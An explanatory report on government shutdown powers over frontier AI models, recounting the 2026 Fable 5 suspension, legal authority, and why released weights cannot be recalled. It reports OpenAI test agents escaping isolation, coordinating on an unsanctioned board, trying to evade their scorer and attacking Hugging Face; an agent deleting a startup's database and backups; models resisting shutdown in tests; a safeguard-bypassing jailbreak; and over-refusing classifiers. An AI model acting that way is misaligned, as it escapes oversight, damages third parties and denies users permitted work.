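# Government Shutdown Powers over Frontier AI, and Why Copied Model Weights Cannot Be Recalled

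## What does it mean to shut down an AI model?

A government shutdown power is the legal authority to order a company to slow, suspend or stop an AI model that people already use. Legislators in the United States and elsewhere are considering such powers for frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models of their time (each law defines them by its own test of computing power, cost or revenue). Because a model is a file, a government can stop it only on machines whose operators obey the order.

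### Weights and inference

Today's leading AI models are neural networks, which consist of many layers of simple, connected calculating units. Each connection has a numerical strength, called a weight. Training starts from more or less random weights. The developer feeds the network billions or trillions of examples, and software adjusts the weights to reduce the network's mistakes until its outputs become useful. The finished set of numbers, known as the model weights, determines how the model behaves. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) estimates that the first stage of training takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips, and that developing a leading system from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars.

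Inference means running the trained model. When someone types a question into a chatbot, software turns the text into numbers and passes them through the model's layers, multiplying by the weights. This produces a probability for every possible next fragment of text. The software picks a fragment, adds it to the text and repeats the process. An AI agent, which is a model connected to tools such as a web browser, works the same way, except that some of the generated text consists of commands that the surrounding software carries out.

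Nothing in this loop alters the weights. *Defining AI Models and AI Systems* (2026) classifies the weights as a part that usually stays fixed after deployment, while the intermediate numbers in a calculation disappear when it ends. A company can therefore halt inference mid-sentence without losing anything from the model except that sentence. The weights file stays intact, and the company can start the same model again an hour or a year later.

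The distinction between a model and a system also matters for shutdown orders. GPT-5 is a model, while ChatGPT is a system that combines several models with a chat window, content filters and web access. Closing ChatGPT would not by itself stop GPT-5, because other companies' products can send requests to the model through an application programming interface (API), which lets one program use another. Someone who copies a model's weights gets the model without the filters its developer built around it.

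### One file, many machines

The weights of the top open models take up about one terabyte, according to *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026), a paper on how governments could lose the ability to restrain AI. That much data fits on an ordinary external drive and takes a little more than two hours to send over a steady one-gigabit connection. Barnett also notes that training a model may take 10,000 or 100,000 graphics processing units (GPUs, the usual chips for this work), but the trained model can run on a cluster of only a few.

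A developer loads the same weights file onto many groups of chips, each of which answers a share of the requests. Switching off one group leaves the rest running. Copies exist even before the model has any customers because, as Barnett notes, training spreads instances of the weights across different hardware and saves numerous checkpoints.

Selling access to a model further increases the number of places where it runs. *Beyond Training* (2026), a survey of ways to govern AI at the point of inference, reports that customers can reach Claude models through Anthropic, Amazon Bedrock and Google Vertex AI, and OpenAI's models through OpenAI, Amazon and Microsoft. Decentralised networks such as Petals go further by splitting a single request among computers in different places, whose owners need not know or trust one another.

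### Who has the power to stop it

Users reach a hosted model over a network, while the developer or its cloud partners keep the weights. An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone may download and run. People often loosely call these models "open source", though most developers publish the weights without the training data or code. Weights can also get out without the developer's consent, through theft or leaks.

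While only the developer and its cloud partners hold the weights, they have the power to stop the model. Toh and Jain (2026), in *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)*, write that a developer hosting a model can monitor use, limit the rate of requests, revoke a customer's access, update the safeguards, or discontinue the model. OpenAI used this kind of control in April 2025, when it restored the previous version of GPT-4o after outside testers found that an updated version flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026), in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, give this as their example of a reversible release. Each cloud company can also stop the copies on its own machines. A government that can compel these few companies can stop the model everywhere, provided that the order also covers the copies the developer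 runs for its own staff, which would keep running if only public access were cut off.

If someone steals the weights, the developer can still shut down the model on its own servers but not on the thief's. Only the holder of the stolen copy, or a state that can find and compel the holder, can stop that copy from running. Barnett thinks authorities might be able to intervene while a limited group has the file, but considers it extremely difficult to verify that nobody in the group has passed on a copy. A shutdown order to the developer at this point would cut off its lawful customers and leave the thief with a working model.

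After an open release, anyone with a copy of the model can shut down that copy, but nobody can shut down all of them. Toh and Jain describe the loss of control copy by copy, which seems right, because the developer still fully controls the service it runs itself but has no control over a file on someone else's disk. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) adds that a developer has no central way to see how people use, adapt or share the weights, so it could not list everyone it would need to ask to stop. When Casper and colleagues wrote, OpenAI's open-weight model gpt-oss-120b was being downloaded more than 3 million times a month from the model-sharing site Hugging Face. That figure counts downloads rather than separate users, but even a small fraction of it would mean a great many places to search.

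Casper and colleagues acknowledge that ending service can still make an open model much less accessible, since many people use whatever is easiest to reach. But they say there is no reliable way to prevent people from using and sharing copies that already exist. People also make derived models from those copies, by altering the weights or by training another model on the outputs, and an order that names only the original may not cover them.

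Once a model's weights have been stolen or openly released, there is no known way to restore the developer's sole control over them. Capable models are released openly too. In February 2026, the *International AI Safety Report* estimated that the leading closed models were less than a year ahead of the leading open-weight ones on prominent benchmarks.

### Throttling, suspension, shutdown, withdrawal, recall and deletion

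People use these words almost interchangeably in public debate, so an invented example helps to distinguish them. A company called Harrow trains a model called Tern and serves it through two cloud companies, one with machines in Oregon and the other in Frankfurt. For now, only these three companies have the weights.

Throttling means slowing or limiting the service without stopping it. Harrow gives Tern fewer chips, or lowers the number of requests each customer may send. Developers already use this control for billing and to manage load, so changing a limit needs no new equipment. *Beyond Training* reports that Anthropic's published limits run from 50 requests a minute in the lowest tier to 4,000 in a high one. Moving a customer from the higher limit to the lower would cut the requests it can make by almost 99 percent.

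In a suspension, Harrow temporarily refuses requests from one account or from everyone, and expects to resume service. A shutdown stops all inference of Tern wherever the order applies. If the order covers Oregon but not Frankfurt, Tern keeps running in Frankfurt. On any one machine, suspending and shutting down may be the same operation, but they differ in how long the stop lasts and what has to happen before service returns. The July 13 text of the U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) lists throttling, suspending and shutting down as separate measures but doesn't define any of them.

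Deletion goes further and destroys the weights, including backups and training checkpoints, so Harrow would have to train Tern again. A shutdown need not include deletion, and the same bill would require a company under an emergency order to preserve the weights. Harrow could also destroy every copy and still be unable to prove it to an outsider.

A year later Harrow publishes the weights, and a thousand people download them. Withdrawal means ending further supply. Harrow can do this by taking down the download page and closing its own service, but the thousand copies stay where they are. Recall means getting those copies back, disabling them or otherwise taking them out of use. Harrow has no list of the downloaders and no connection to their machines.

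| Measure | Tern on the two clouds | Tern on the downloaders' machines |
|---|---|---|
| Throttling | Slower or fewer answers | No effect |
| Suspension | No answers until service resumes | No effect |
| Shutdown | No inference; the weights stay in storage | No effect, unless the order also binds the downloaders and they obey |
| Withdrawal | Harrow stops supplying Tern | Existing copies keep working |
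| Recall | The cloud companies return or disable their copies | Needs every holder's cooperation, or some means of disabling each copy |
| Deletion | No file left to restart | One surviving copy is enough to bring Tern back |

Writers on the subject do not follow these definitions. *The Law of Stop* (Perez, 2026) says that Anthropic "withdrew" two models in June 2026 after a government directive. Access was back by July 1, so this was a suspension by the definitions above.

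### Three questions inside "kill switch"

Perez, a professor of law at Bar-Ilan University, objects to the phrase "kill switch" because it makes stopping an AI system sound like an engineering task, when much of the difficulty is deciding who may order a stop and who is accountable if that order is wrong. The phrase conflates at least three questions, which can have different answers for the same model.

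One question is whether a stop is technically possible. For hosted models, it mostly is. *Beyond Training* rates both throttling and an off-switch at inference as deployable now, because Amazon, Anthropic, Google and OpenAI all document some version of them. But most of the procedures these companies document are for cutting off an abusive customer or retiring an old version after notice, which is narrower than a government would want in an emergency. The suspension of June 2026 is better evidence that a developer can stop a current model for everyone at short notice. Agents may be harder to stop, because a sufficiently capable one might work around an attempt to interrupt it. Perez treats this as the point where AI differs from older machinery.

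A shutdown also requires lawful authority. A developer can close its own service, subject to its contracts. A government needs a law that lets it order a shutdown, and the June directive took the form of an export control, a kind of measure meant to keep sensitive technology from foreigners. A government with the authority to order a shutdown may still be unable to carry it out itself. Under the AI Kill Switch Act, as Anadolu Agency explained in July 2026, the company would have to shut down the model, and officials would check afterwards.

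Once a model's weights have spread, neither good engineering nor clear law can ensure that a shutdown reaches every copy. OpenAI has working controls over its own services, and Congress could give an official unquestioned power to order gpt-oss-120b shut down, but anyone with a downloaded copy could ignore the order and keep running it. For a purely hosted model, the controls exist and a few companies hold all the copies, but there is no law written for the purpose, at least in the United States.

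### Where the law stands

As of early December 2026, the United States has no federal statute written specifically for ordering the shutdown of a frontier model. Perez found in October that state AI laws did not provide this power either. They require reporting, assessment or disclosure, but do not authorize anyone to interrupt a running system.

Several bills would create such a power. The AI Kill Switch Act (H.R. 9917) would give it to the Department of Homeland Security, which could issue emergency orders that bind a company before any full hearing. Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced the bill on July 23, 2026. It was still in the House Homeland Security Committee on November 26, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026). Lieu wants it passed before this Congress ends on January 3, 2027; otherwise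 its sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

Three other proposals would place the power in the Commerce Department: a revised FRONTIER Act, the MONITOR Act, and the SAFE AI Act, which is still a discussion draft. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compared them on December 4. All three would let the government block dangerous models. For an open-weight model, it matters greatly whether the government acts before or after release, because copies exist once the weights are out. The SAFE AI Act would also let the Commerce Secretary issue emergency halting orders almost as soon as it became law, while most of its other measures would wait 18 months.

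## How have deployed AI models been stopped so far?

The US government has already taken a frontier model offline, with none of these bills in force. In June 2026 the Commerce Department used export-control law against two Anthropic models. It sent the order to Anthropic in a private letter, and the company cut off every user the same evening. Lawyers still dispute whether the law allowed the order.

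### The directive of June 12

In April 2026 Anthropic announced Mythos, a model exceptionally good at finding and exploiting software flaws. It gave access to only about fifty organisations, through a cyber-defence programme called Project Glasswing. On June 9 it released Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5, which share one underlying model (Anthropic, *Redeploying Fable 5*, 2026). Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went to a small number of Glasswing partners. Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public with classifiers, smaller AI systems that check requests and answers for signs of danger. When a request touched on cybersecurity, biology or chemistry, the classifiers sent it to a weaker model.

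A week before the release, President Trump had signed an executive order directing agencies to set up a voluntary framework for developers to show the government new models up to 30 days before release. A source close to Anthropic said in Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) that the company had also told officials several times that Fable was coming on June 9, and that nobody objected.

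On the evening of Thursday, June 11, Amazon called administration officials about a report by its researchers, who had found a way around Fable's safeguards. Amazon is a major investor in Anthropic and sells access to its models. At least five other companies also called. Officials spent hours on Friday trying to persuade Anthropic to pull the model, without success. An Anthropic source told Axios that the government phoned at 1 p.m. Eastern time and gave the company 90 minutes to take both models down, citing a "national security threat" but giving no details.

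Anthropic received the written directive at 5:21 p.m., according to its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). The directive's central sentence, quoted in News Times' *Lutnick's Letter to Anthropic Warned of Curbs on Top AI Models* (2026), required Anthropic, until further notice, to apply for an individual licence before exporting or transferring either model to any destination worldwide, or to any "foreign person" anywhere.

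Accounts differ on how long the company had to comply. Legion LegalTech, a customer that later sued, said in its complaint that the order allowed about 90 minutes, according to TechRadar's *'Way out of line'*. The Axios source attributes the 90-minute deadline to the earlier phone call, before any written order. It is clearer when users lost access. Willison (2026), in *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5*, a blog post with the same title as Anthropic's, published the log of a script that sent Fable a greeting about once a minute. The model answered just before 9:58 p.m. and returned an error at 9:59, more than four and a half hours after the letter. The log covers only one user's connection, but it matches Axios' report that access ended by about 10 p.m.

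### Why Americans lost access too

The directive barred foreign nationals, including those living in the United States and those on Anthropic's own staff, but not American users. It took effect immediately, and Anthropic says it could not reliably check each user's nationality right away. It therefore cut off everyone. The company was already blocking users in hostile countries, but citizenship is harder to check because a network address shows only roughly where someone is.

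An order covering some users therefore became a worldwide suspension. Woodward and Rogoyski (2026) point out in *Sovereign by necessity?* that businesses and governments in allied countries lost the models without warning and with no contractual remedy. This is a risk whenever a government order makes a distinction that the developer's controls cannot enforce.

### Was the danger real?

Anthropic complied and objected the same evening. Its statement said the government had given only verbal evidence of a narrow jailbreak, meaning a way of phrasing requests that gets past a model's safeguards. The jailbreak amounted to asking Fable to read a particular codebase and fix its flaws. Anthropic said other public models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could find the same flaws without the jailbreak. It objected to pulling a product used by hundreds of millions of people on such grounds, and thought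 the same standard, if applied to everyone, would halt nearly all new releases. Still, it accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe deployments through an open process set out in statute.

Two weeks of testing strengthened Anthropic's case. Several less capable models, including Kimi K2.7 from the Chinese developer Moonshot AI, found every vulnerability in the Amazon report. Anthropic also found that every model it tried, down to its own Claude Haiku 4.5, could reproduce the report's one working exploit demonstration. Anthropic was defending its own product, but Katie Moussouris, who runs the security firm Luta Security and read the report at Anthropic's invitation, also told Axios that the government's response seemed "way out of line" with the contents. More than a hundred cybersecurity leaders argued the same in an open letter, according to Atlantic Council's *The Fable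 5 shutdown and the troubling precedent it sets*.

If they are right, the order took very little away from attackers, who could have switched to another model. But the officials were worried about more than the examples in the report. Fable was Mythos with added safeguards, and a hole in those safeguards might have given the public some of the capabilities Anthropic had reserved for vetted defenders. The bypass worked on easy flaws, but that does not show how well it would work on hard ones. Anthropic says the technique exposed no ability unique to Mythos, and the government has not published any finding that contradicts this.

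Officials also blamed Anthropic's attitude. One described the export controls to Politico as "a last resort" after hours of pleading with the company to cooperate, and a source familiar with the government's thinking told Axios that none of this would have happened had Anthropic fixed the problem or paused access. Jeffrey Kessler, head of the Commerce Department's export-control bureau, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), defended the decision before the House Foreign Affairs Committee in July. According to S&P Global (2026), he said the decision rested on the government's evaluation of the risk, not on a phone call, and that the department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) does such assessments. That fits poorly with Anthropic's report that CAISI's researchers tested Fable's old and new safeguards and agreed that they were extraordinarily strong.

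The Pentagon had labelled Anthropic a supply-chain risk in March, and the two were in court over it. This dispute may or may not have influenced the June decision, but it made the lack of published evidence more damaging, because outsiders could not tell whether the decision was motivated by security or by hostility toward the company.

### The price of restoration

Access came back in stages, with the underlying weights unchanged. On June 26 the government approved Mythos 5 for a set of US organisations. On June 30 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote that the models no longer needed a licence, and on July 1 Anthropic reopened Fable 5 to users worldwide on its own services. The versions sold through Amazon, Google and Microsoft were to follow as quickly as possible.

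Anthropic did have to change the models' safeguards, and it worked with the government to train a new classifier that blocks the technique described in the Amazon report more than 99 percent of the time. The classifier also flags harmless requests more often during ordinary coding and debugging.

According to the Atlantic Council, Lutnick's letter said that Anthropic had also agreed to look for security risks proactively, coordinate with the government on future models, report malicious activity, and confine Mythos 5 to approved US organisations. Anthropic published its own list of commitments, some of which continued earlier work. The company would give government testers early access to models that advance the frontier in areas relevant to national security, and to their safeguards. It would also tell officials about serious jailbreaks and set aside computing power for joint research.

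None of this appeared in the sentence that had shut the models down, which called only for licence applications. The suspension gave the government leverage, which it used to negotiate privately over later releases. Perez credits the episode with an orderly reopening conditioned on evidence, which most existing rules on stopping AI neglect. But another developer could not tell from the June correspondence what it would have to do to get a suspended model back.

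### Did the Commerce Department have the authority?

The directive took the form of an "is informed" letter, which BIS uses to tell a particular company confidentially that it now needs a licence for something. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* examined the letter after Bloomberg published it on June 16. One rule cited in the letter concerns military-intelligence uses by users from a defined set of countries, such as Russia, China and Venezuela, but the letter covered foreign persons from all countries and did not explain which military-intelligence use the models made possible. The letter also cited a law that allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security.

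A more basic question is whether answering a prompt counts as an export. Handing over the weights probably would, since the weights are the technology, but a Fable user only sends and receives text.

For foreigners inside the United States, the department had to rely on the idea of a "deemed export", which treats giving controlled technology to a foreign person there as sending it to that person's home country. This applies only if the company "releases" the technology. BIS itself said in 2016 that potential access alone is not a release, and it has treated cloud computing as a service outside these rules.

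The department's best reply is probably to point to distillation, in which outsiders ask a model a huge number of questions and train their own model on the answers. Anthropic has itself complained that Chinese laboratories do this. If enough access lets someone extract a model's abilities, then perhaps access amounts to a slow release. The Harvard essay answers with an analogy from ordinary software. The rules exclude the version of a program that a computer runs from deemed exports, even though a skilled engineer can, with difficulty, reconstruct the human-readable source code from it.

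Alan Rozenshtein, a law professor, has suggested another route, in which an individual answer might count as controlled technology if it contained information necessary to build a regulated item. That avoids the problem of release, because the user plainly receives the answer. But the letter named the models, not particular outputs. Sanctions law does not obviously help either, since Congress has barred its use against "informational materials". The essay concludes that the legal backing was novel and uncertain, but does not call the order unlawful.

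It also mentions that the export rules have an exception for software that a company has already distributed widely, and says Anthropic could plausibly rely on it. The exception seems to fit openly published weights better than it fits Fable. So the export rules, the only legal tool the government has used to stop a frontier model, may be weakest against open-weight models, which are also the hardest to stop in practice.

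### Questions from Congress, and a lawsuit that ended early

Four members of the House wrote to Lutnick on June 18: Sam Liccardo, Jay Obernolte, Scott Franklin and Ted Lieu, who introduced the AI Kill Switch Act five weeks later. The Office of Rep. Liccardo's *Letter to Commerce Department on Frontier Model Export Controls* (2026) contains twelve questions. The members asked for the exact legal authority and technical evidence behind the order. They asked whether other models, including open-weight models still in public use, had the same capability, and whether the department had judged them by the same standard. They also asked who would decide whether access could resume, and by what criteria.

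Kessler said at the July hearing that no other department had formally reviewed the decision because an "is informed" letter does not require it. An ordinary export-licence application also goes to the State, Defense and Energy Departments. The order withdrew a product worldwide, yet it went through fewer formal checks than a request to ship a single controlled item. Gregory Meeks, the committee's senior Democrat, complained that the administration was increasingly making major policy through private letters to individual companies.

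A court might have decided whether the directive was lawful. Legion LegalTech, a US company that had built its legal software on Fable, sued in federal court in Washington on June 23. It claimed a contractual right to use the model and said the directive exceeded export-control and sanctions law, according to MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US to undo Fable 5* (2026). The Next Web's *Legion LegalTech sues US over Anthropic Fable 5 and Mythos 5 shutdown* (2026) reports that the company asked the judge to throw out the directive, said it would seek an injunction, and called the harm to its business "existential".

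Legion dropped the case after the models came back. One of its lawyers, quoted in Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360*, said every company building on American AI still faces "the same threat of arbitrary disruption". The government neither won nor lost, so it can still use the theory behind the directive. Short suspensions may often end without a ruling in this way, because even nineteen days, a long time for a company that depends on a model, is very little time for a federal lawsuit.

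### GPT-5.6 and licensing in practice

While Fable was still offline, OpenAI was about to launch GPT-5.6. Two White House offices, one for cybersecurity and one for science and technology policy, asked OpenAI to release the model first to a small group of government-approved partners. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) called this the first time the US government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before its launch. OpenAI agreed and began the preview with 20 partners on June 26, and chief executive Sam Altman told employees that the government was approving access customer by customer, according to Quartz (2026).

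OpenAI said publicly that it did not think this kind of process should become the long-term default. On July 7 the administration told OpenAI it could launch the model broadly, as Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported, and the public got GPT-5.6 two days later. The government had delayed general access by about two weeks, rather than stopping a deployed model. It issued no order and relied, as Perez notes, on voluntary agreements that date back to 2024.

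Conner (2026), in the October Lawfare article *The Many Open Questions*, calls the result a de facto licensing system. The administration had still not published its voluntary framework, so it was unclear which models the framework covers, who has access to it, and whether a participating company may also share its models with foreign governments. Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026) notes that the June executive order never required publication and classifies the process for testing models' advanced hacking skills.

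Conner had set out the reasoning earlier, in Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*. Conner argues that no single step created a licence, but the government now sets the standards a model must meet and decides who may have it early and when everyone else can. Conner sees the export controls on Anthropic as the implied threat behind each polite request. Conner allows that a government may need to restrict a dangerous model, and that the action against Mythos may have been legitimate, but objects that one president can impose such restrictions in secret, and so could favour a political ally or hold back a competitor.

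Developers now have to plan for something like licensing, although the law does not require it. The executive order states that nothing in the relevant section authorises mandatory licensing or preclearance of new models, and OpenAI would have broken no known law by launching on schedule. But Kessler's testimony supports Conner. Asked whether the government could compel the next laboratory to come forward voluntarily, Kessler replied that companies now know the bureau has tools to limit a model's spread if they don't follow the path in the order. Anthropic had turned down a request on June 12 and received a binding directive later that day.

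### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026, Hugging Face needed to stop an attack by AI agents, but it had no authority over them and did not know whose they were. The agents came from an internal OpenAI test of its models' hacking abilities, run with reduced safeguards. OpenAI meant to keep the roughly 1,200 agents in the test isolated from one another. According to Perez, the agents found a way to communicate, set up a message board, got onto the open internet and tried to evade the automated scorer grading them. About 700 of them took part in the attack, which compromised Hugging Face's infrastructure.

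Hugging Face's security team, helped by its own AI agents, noticed the intrusion and stopped it without knowing where it came from. OpenAI traced the intrusion to its own test four days later and disclosed the incident on July 21. The first public account described a single system that had strayed while pursuing the goal of its evaluation.

Two reports on August 26 replaced that account. One was OpenAI's technical report, and the other was an independent investigation by Hjalmar Wijk, Ajeya Cotra and Ryan Greenblatt for METR, which evaluates frontier models, and Redwood Research, which studies how to keep control of AI systems that might misbehave. They found that the agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages on the unsanctioned board. The attack seemed to come mainly from trying to understand how the scorer worked, and much less from trying to steal the answers.

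Woodward and Rogoyski object to the popular description of these models as having "gone rogue". They argue that people at OpenAI chose to weaken the safeguards and failed to seal the test environment, and that the models followed their instructions to find complex paths through a computer system. The claim about OpenAI holds up well. The claim about the models relies on the July accounts and is harder to reconcile with the August findings, because agents that organise a message board across a barrier meant to separate them are doing more than following a loosely worded instruction.

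The four days matter more than the label for anyone designing a shutdown power. Hugging Face could remove the agents from its own systems but did not control the models. A government that wanted to help would not have known which company to order to shut them down. Because the agents were part of an internal test, an order covering only OpenAI's public services would not have stopped them.

### How often does anyone stop a harmful system?

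Three episodes in two months are weak evidence of what usually happens. Perez examined a broader set of about 1,400 real-world incidents of AI harm. Two language models from different laboratories coded the incidents independently, following a protocol fixed in advance. Using two coders helps expose judgements that depend on one model's quirks, and fixing the protocol first makes it harder to adjust the categories to get a preferred result. Perez retained 1,213 incidents for the analysis and found no stop in roughly 80 percent of them.

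The 80 percent figure may make stops look rarer than they are, because incidents get recorded when something goes wrong, and a system switched off in time may never enter the data. A company may also fix or withdraw a product quietly, leaving no record for a coder to find. Two language models can make the same mistakes, so agreement between them is weaker evidence than agreement between people who know the cases. The incidents also cover AI harm in general, so the figure is not an estimate of how often anyone fails to stop a frontier model.

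More usefully, the study classified cases where a stop had been possible but nobody made one, by whether the legal authority or the technical capacity to stop the system was missing. These classifications are the least certain part of the coding because they are judgements about events that never took place, but the pattern makes sense. For informational, economic and societal harms, the missing element was mostly legal or institutional. For example, a company can usually take down a service that produces false claims about people, but often nobody outside the company can make it do so. For physical harms and agentic systems, the missing element was mostly technical. An agent that is deleting files may finish before anyone can interrupt it, even if someone has the legal authority to stop it.

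A new shutdown power would supply legal authority. Perez's findings imply that this would help most with the first group of harms and least with agents, the systems that worry many of the power's supporters. The Hugging Face incident does not fit neatly into either group, because OpenAI had the right to stop its own agents but did not know for four days that they were the attackers.

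## What happens when a hosted model is throttled or shut down?

OpenAI took four days to learn that its agents had attacked Hugging Face. Even if officials know which model to stop and send the order to the right company, engineers still have to carry it out on many machines, some of which belong to other firms. They can act at several points between the customer and the chips, and what they stop depends on where they act.

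### Following the order through the service

A customer's software sends an access key, a secret string that identifies the account, with each request to a hosted model. According to *Beyond Training*, the large providers can grant or revoke access for a whole organisation, for one project inside it, or for a single key. Harrow, the fictional developer of the model Tern, could therefore cut off one suspicious project at a bank without interrupting the bank's other software.

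Account rules can also take a model away from everyone. On July 17, 2026, Anthropic's service mistakenly began requiring usage credits for Fable 5, and users could not select the model for about 1.2 hours, according to the outage tracker IsDown's *Elevated errors across Fable 5* (2026). Cutting off particular accounts works only if the company knows which ones to cut, and a banned user may return under another name or with someone else's key.

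The request next reaches a gateway, a set of servers that checks keys, counts requests and passes each one to a group of chips. This is the natural place for a full shutdown, because removing a model from the gateway's list makes the gateway reject every new request for it. LLM Gateway, a company that resells access to other firms' models, did this to Fable 5 during a dispute over usage policy. It told customers that requests for the model would return a clear error and that its routing software would skip the model.

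The June suspension gives some idea of how quickly a hosted model can be shut down. Anthropic posted its suspension notice at 8:50 p.m. Eastern time, nearly three and a half hours after the directive arrived, according to IsDown's *We've suspended access to Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5* (2026). Willison's test connection lasted another 69 minutes. Some of this time presumably went to lawyers and arguments with officials, so the engineering work may have taken much less time.

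The inference servers sit behind the gateway, and their chips hold the weights in memory. If engineers close only the gateway, answers already in progress may still finish. Stopping the inference program cuts those answers off and blocks anyone who has bypassed the gateway. This requires administrative control of the servers, which only the developer or the cloud company that runs them has.

### Copies outside the developer's own service

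TechRound reported that, during an outage in June 2026, Anthropic said customers who reached Claude through Google's Vertex AI or Amazon Bedrock were unaffected. Closing Anthropic's own gateway would therefore not have shut the model down. Amazon alone offered two routes to Fable 5, Bedrock and Claude Platform on AWS, according to its cloud division, AWS (2026).

On June 12 the cloud companies had to act too. Amazon told customers that Anthropic had asked it to revoke access for all users in all regions, according to the notice copied in IsDown's *Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Access* (2026). The notice appeared about 36 minutes after Anthropic's own, if both times on the site are in the same time zone. Amazon had little reason to resist, since it had first raised the alarm about Fable, but Harrow's partner in Frankfurt might want its own lawyers to read an American order before switching off paying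 customers. If an order binds only the developer, whether other hosts stop serving the model depends on their contracts with the developer. Smaller resellers that only forward requests are easier to cut off, because they lose the model when their suppliers stop serving it.

A developer's staff may run the model on research machines that the customer gateway does not control. The June directive applied inside the company by barring Anthropic's foreign employees, but a full shutdown would have to cover every internal test and research tool. Outsiders cannot see these, so officials would need an inventory from the developer and some way to check it.

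A developer may have no access to a model installed on government systems. The Pentagon runs Claude on classified networks through a separate cloud provider. Thiyagu Ramasamy said in sworn testimony for Anthropic that the company loses all access once it hands over a model, according to *Anthropic vs DoW 6*, an essay on the company's lawsuit against the Department of War (the Trump administration's name for the Defense Department). Anthropic cannot push an update either, because the cloud provider and Pentagon reviewers must approve each new version. The company repeated in an April court filing that it had no "kill switch" for these copies, Axios' *Anthropic* (2026) reported.

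The company had a motive to say so, since the Pentagon was accusing it of being able to sabotage military systems. But Judge Rita Lin agreed in August that the company had no backdoor access to models in national security systems, according to MeriTalk. Harrow could fully obey an order and still leave such an installation running. To stop it, officials would have to order the agency or its cloud provider to act, and the agency may have its own reasons to keep the model. The same is true of any private customer that runs the model on its own premises, unless the developer has built in remote control.

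### Measures short of a shutdown

Rate limits are useful when harm depends on volume, as with mass phishing or thousands of agents searching for software flaws, but they help little when a single answer is enough to do the damage. *Beyond Training* notes that Anthropic sets separate limits for large batch jobs and for the agents it hosts, so it could slow automated work while people go on chatting. OpenAI limits both the number of requests and the number of tokens, the fragments of text that a model reads and writes. The token limit matters because a single request can start a very long task.

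Cutting a hosted model's computing power reduces the total work it can do for all users. This suits an emergency in which officials are worried about overall activity but cannot tell which accounts are responsible. However, it delays legitimate users, such as hospitals, as much as attackers. Amazon and Google also sell reserved capacity, so unless the companies are instructed otherwise, the remaining chips might go to the customers who paid for them rather than those who need them most.

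If the danger is limited to one field, the developer can disable that capability and leave the rest. Fable's classifiers block some requests about cybersecurity and biology, either before the model starts or partway through an answer. AWS warns in its documentation that Fable refuses materially more often than earlier Claude models. A provider can also remove a tool, such as the ability to run code. These restrictions let most customers keep working, although classifiers will miss some dangerous requests and block some harmless ones.

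Customers need to know when such a limit applies. Goldman (2026), in *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5*, reported that Anthropic dropped a hidden restriction on using the model for AI research after users accused it of "secret sabotage". Hiding a limit might make sense against a spy who would otherwise try to get around it. For an honest customer, a hidden limit is worse than an error message because they keep receiving answers they don't know to distrust.

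Blocking particular users works well against a known abuser but poorly against a category of people the company cannot identify, as the order about nationality showed. Location controls don't solve that problem. Anthropic has a setting that keeps processing on American machines, but it doesn't identify the people using the model.

Developers can also return to an earlier model, which makes sense when that model doesn't have the fault. One developer's safety framework, quoted in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), mentions this as a response to misuse, with removal from the market or deletion as a last resort. The evaluation criticizes the framework for not specifying what would trigger a pause or removal. Reverting requires that the old model be ready to run and that the developer have enough chips to serve everyone who moves to it.

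All of these controls depend on an operator who wants them to work. *Beyond Training* finds none of its twenty mechanisms adequate against a highly capable state that runs the model itself.

### What an agent leaves running

The program that connects an agent to its tools runs in a loop. It sends the model a description of the situation, carries out the command the model returns, and reports the result. The model may be in Oregon while the loop runs on a customer's computer in Ohio. Anthropic's tools for operating a computer and running commands run on a machine the customer provides. OpenAI also offers an environment of its own.

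Shutting down a hosted model stops an agent that relies on it from choosing new steps, but it does not undo earlier steps or stop programs the agent has already launched. A script that is copying a database keeps running, a job scheduled for midnight still starts on time, and rented servers stay on and continue to cost money until somebody shuts them down.

Stopping a hosted model will often interrupt tasks in progress. AWS (2026) advertises Fable 5.1, released in September, for work that runs for hours and spans many applications. If an agent is stopped after moving half of a company's customer records to a new system, both systems may be left with incorrect data. The program that runs the agent may retry the failed request for hours, or it may crash and lose its log of completed steps.

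The agent's passwords and access keys for email, cloud storage or a bank account also remain valid until the issuer cancels them, and any program with a copy can keep using them. Harrow cannot cancel a customer's bank password and probably does not know that the agent has it.

Work can also pass to another model. Many companies set up their software to switch automatically when their first-choice model fails, and some agents hand parts of a job to models from other developers. Honest customers want this during an outage. But if the order was meant to interrupt a cyberattack, the attack may continue on the next model in the list, perhaps less skilfully, with the same instructions and stolen passwords.

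Sometimes a model does its damage before anyone can respond. In April 2026 a coding agent deleted the main database and backups of PocketOS, a startup that makes software for rental businesses. The founder explained in PYMNTS's *Anthropic Outage Shows AI Is Straining the Digital Stack* that those businesses had customers arriving that Saturday morning to collect vehicles. Shutting down the model at that point would not have restored their bookings.

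Perez argues for a legal duty to maintain the ability to stop an agent at every site where someone can halt it. For most agents, customers as well as developers would need to be able to end the agent's loop, kill the programs it started and cancel its credentials. They would also need a log of its actions to know what to look for. Customers would have to prepare all this in advance, because a government order to Harrow gives them no new controls. Gruetzemacher (2026) notes that some AI systems have resisted shutdown in research tests, which is another reason to have several places to stop an agent.

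### What a stop costs the people who depend on the model

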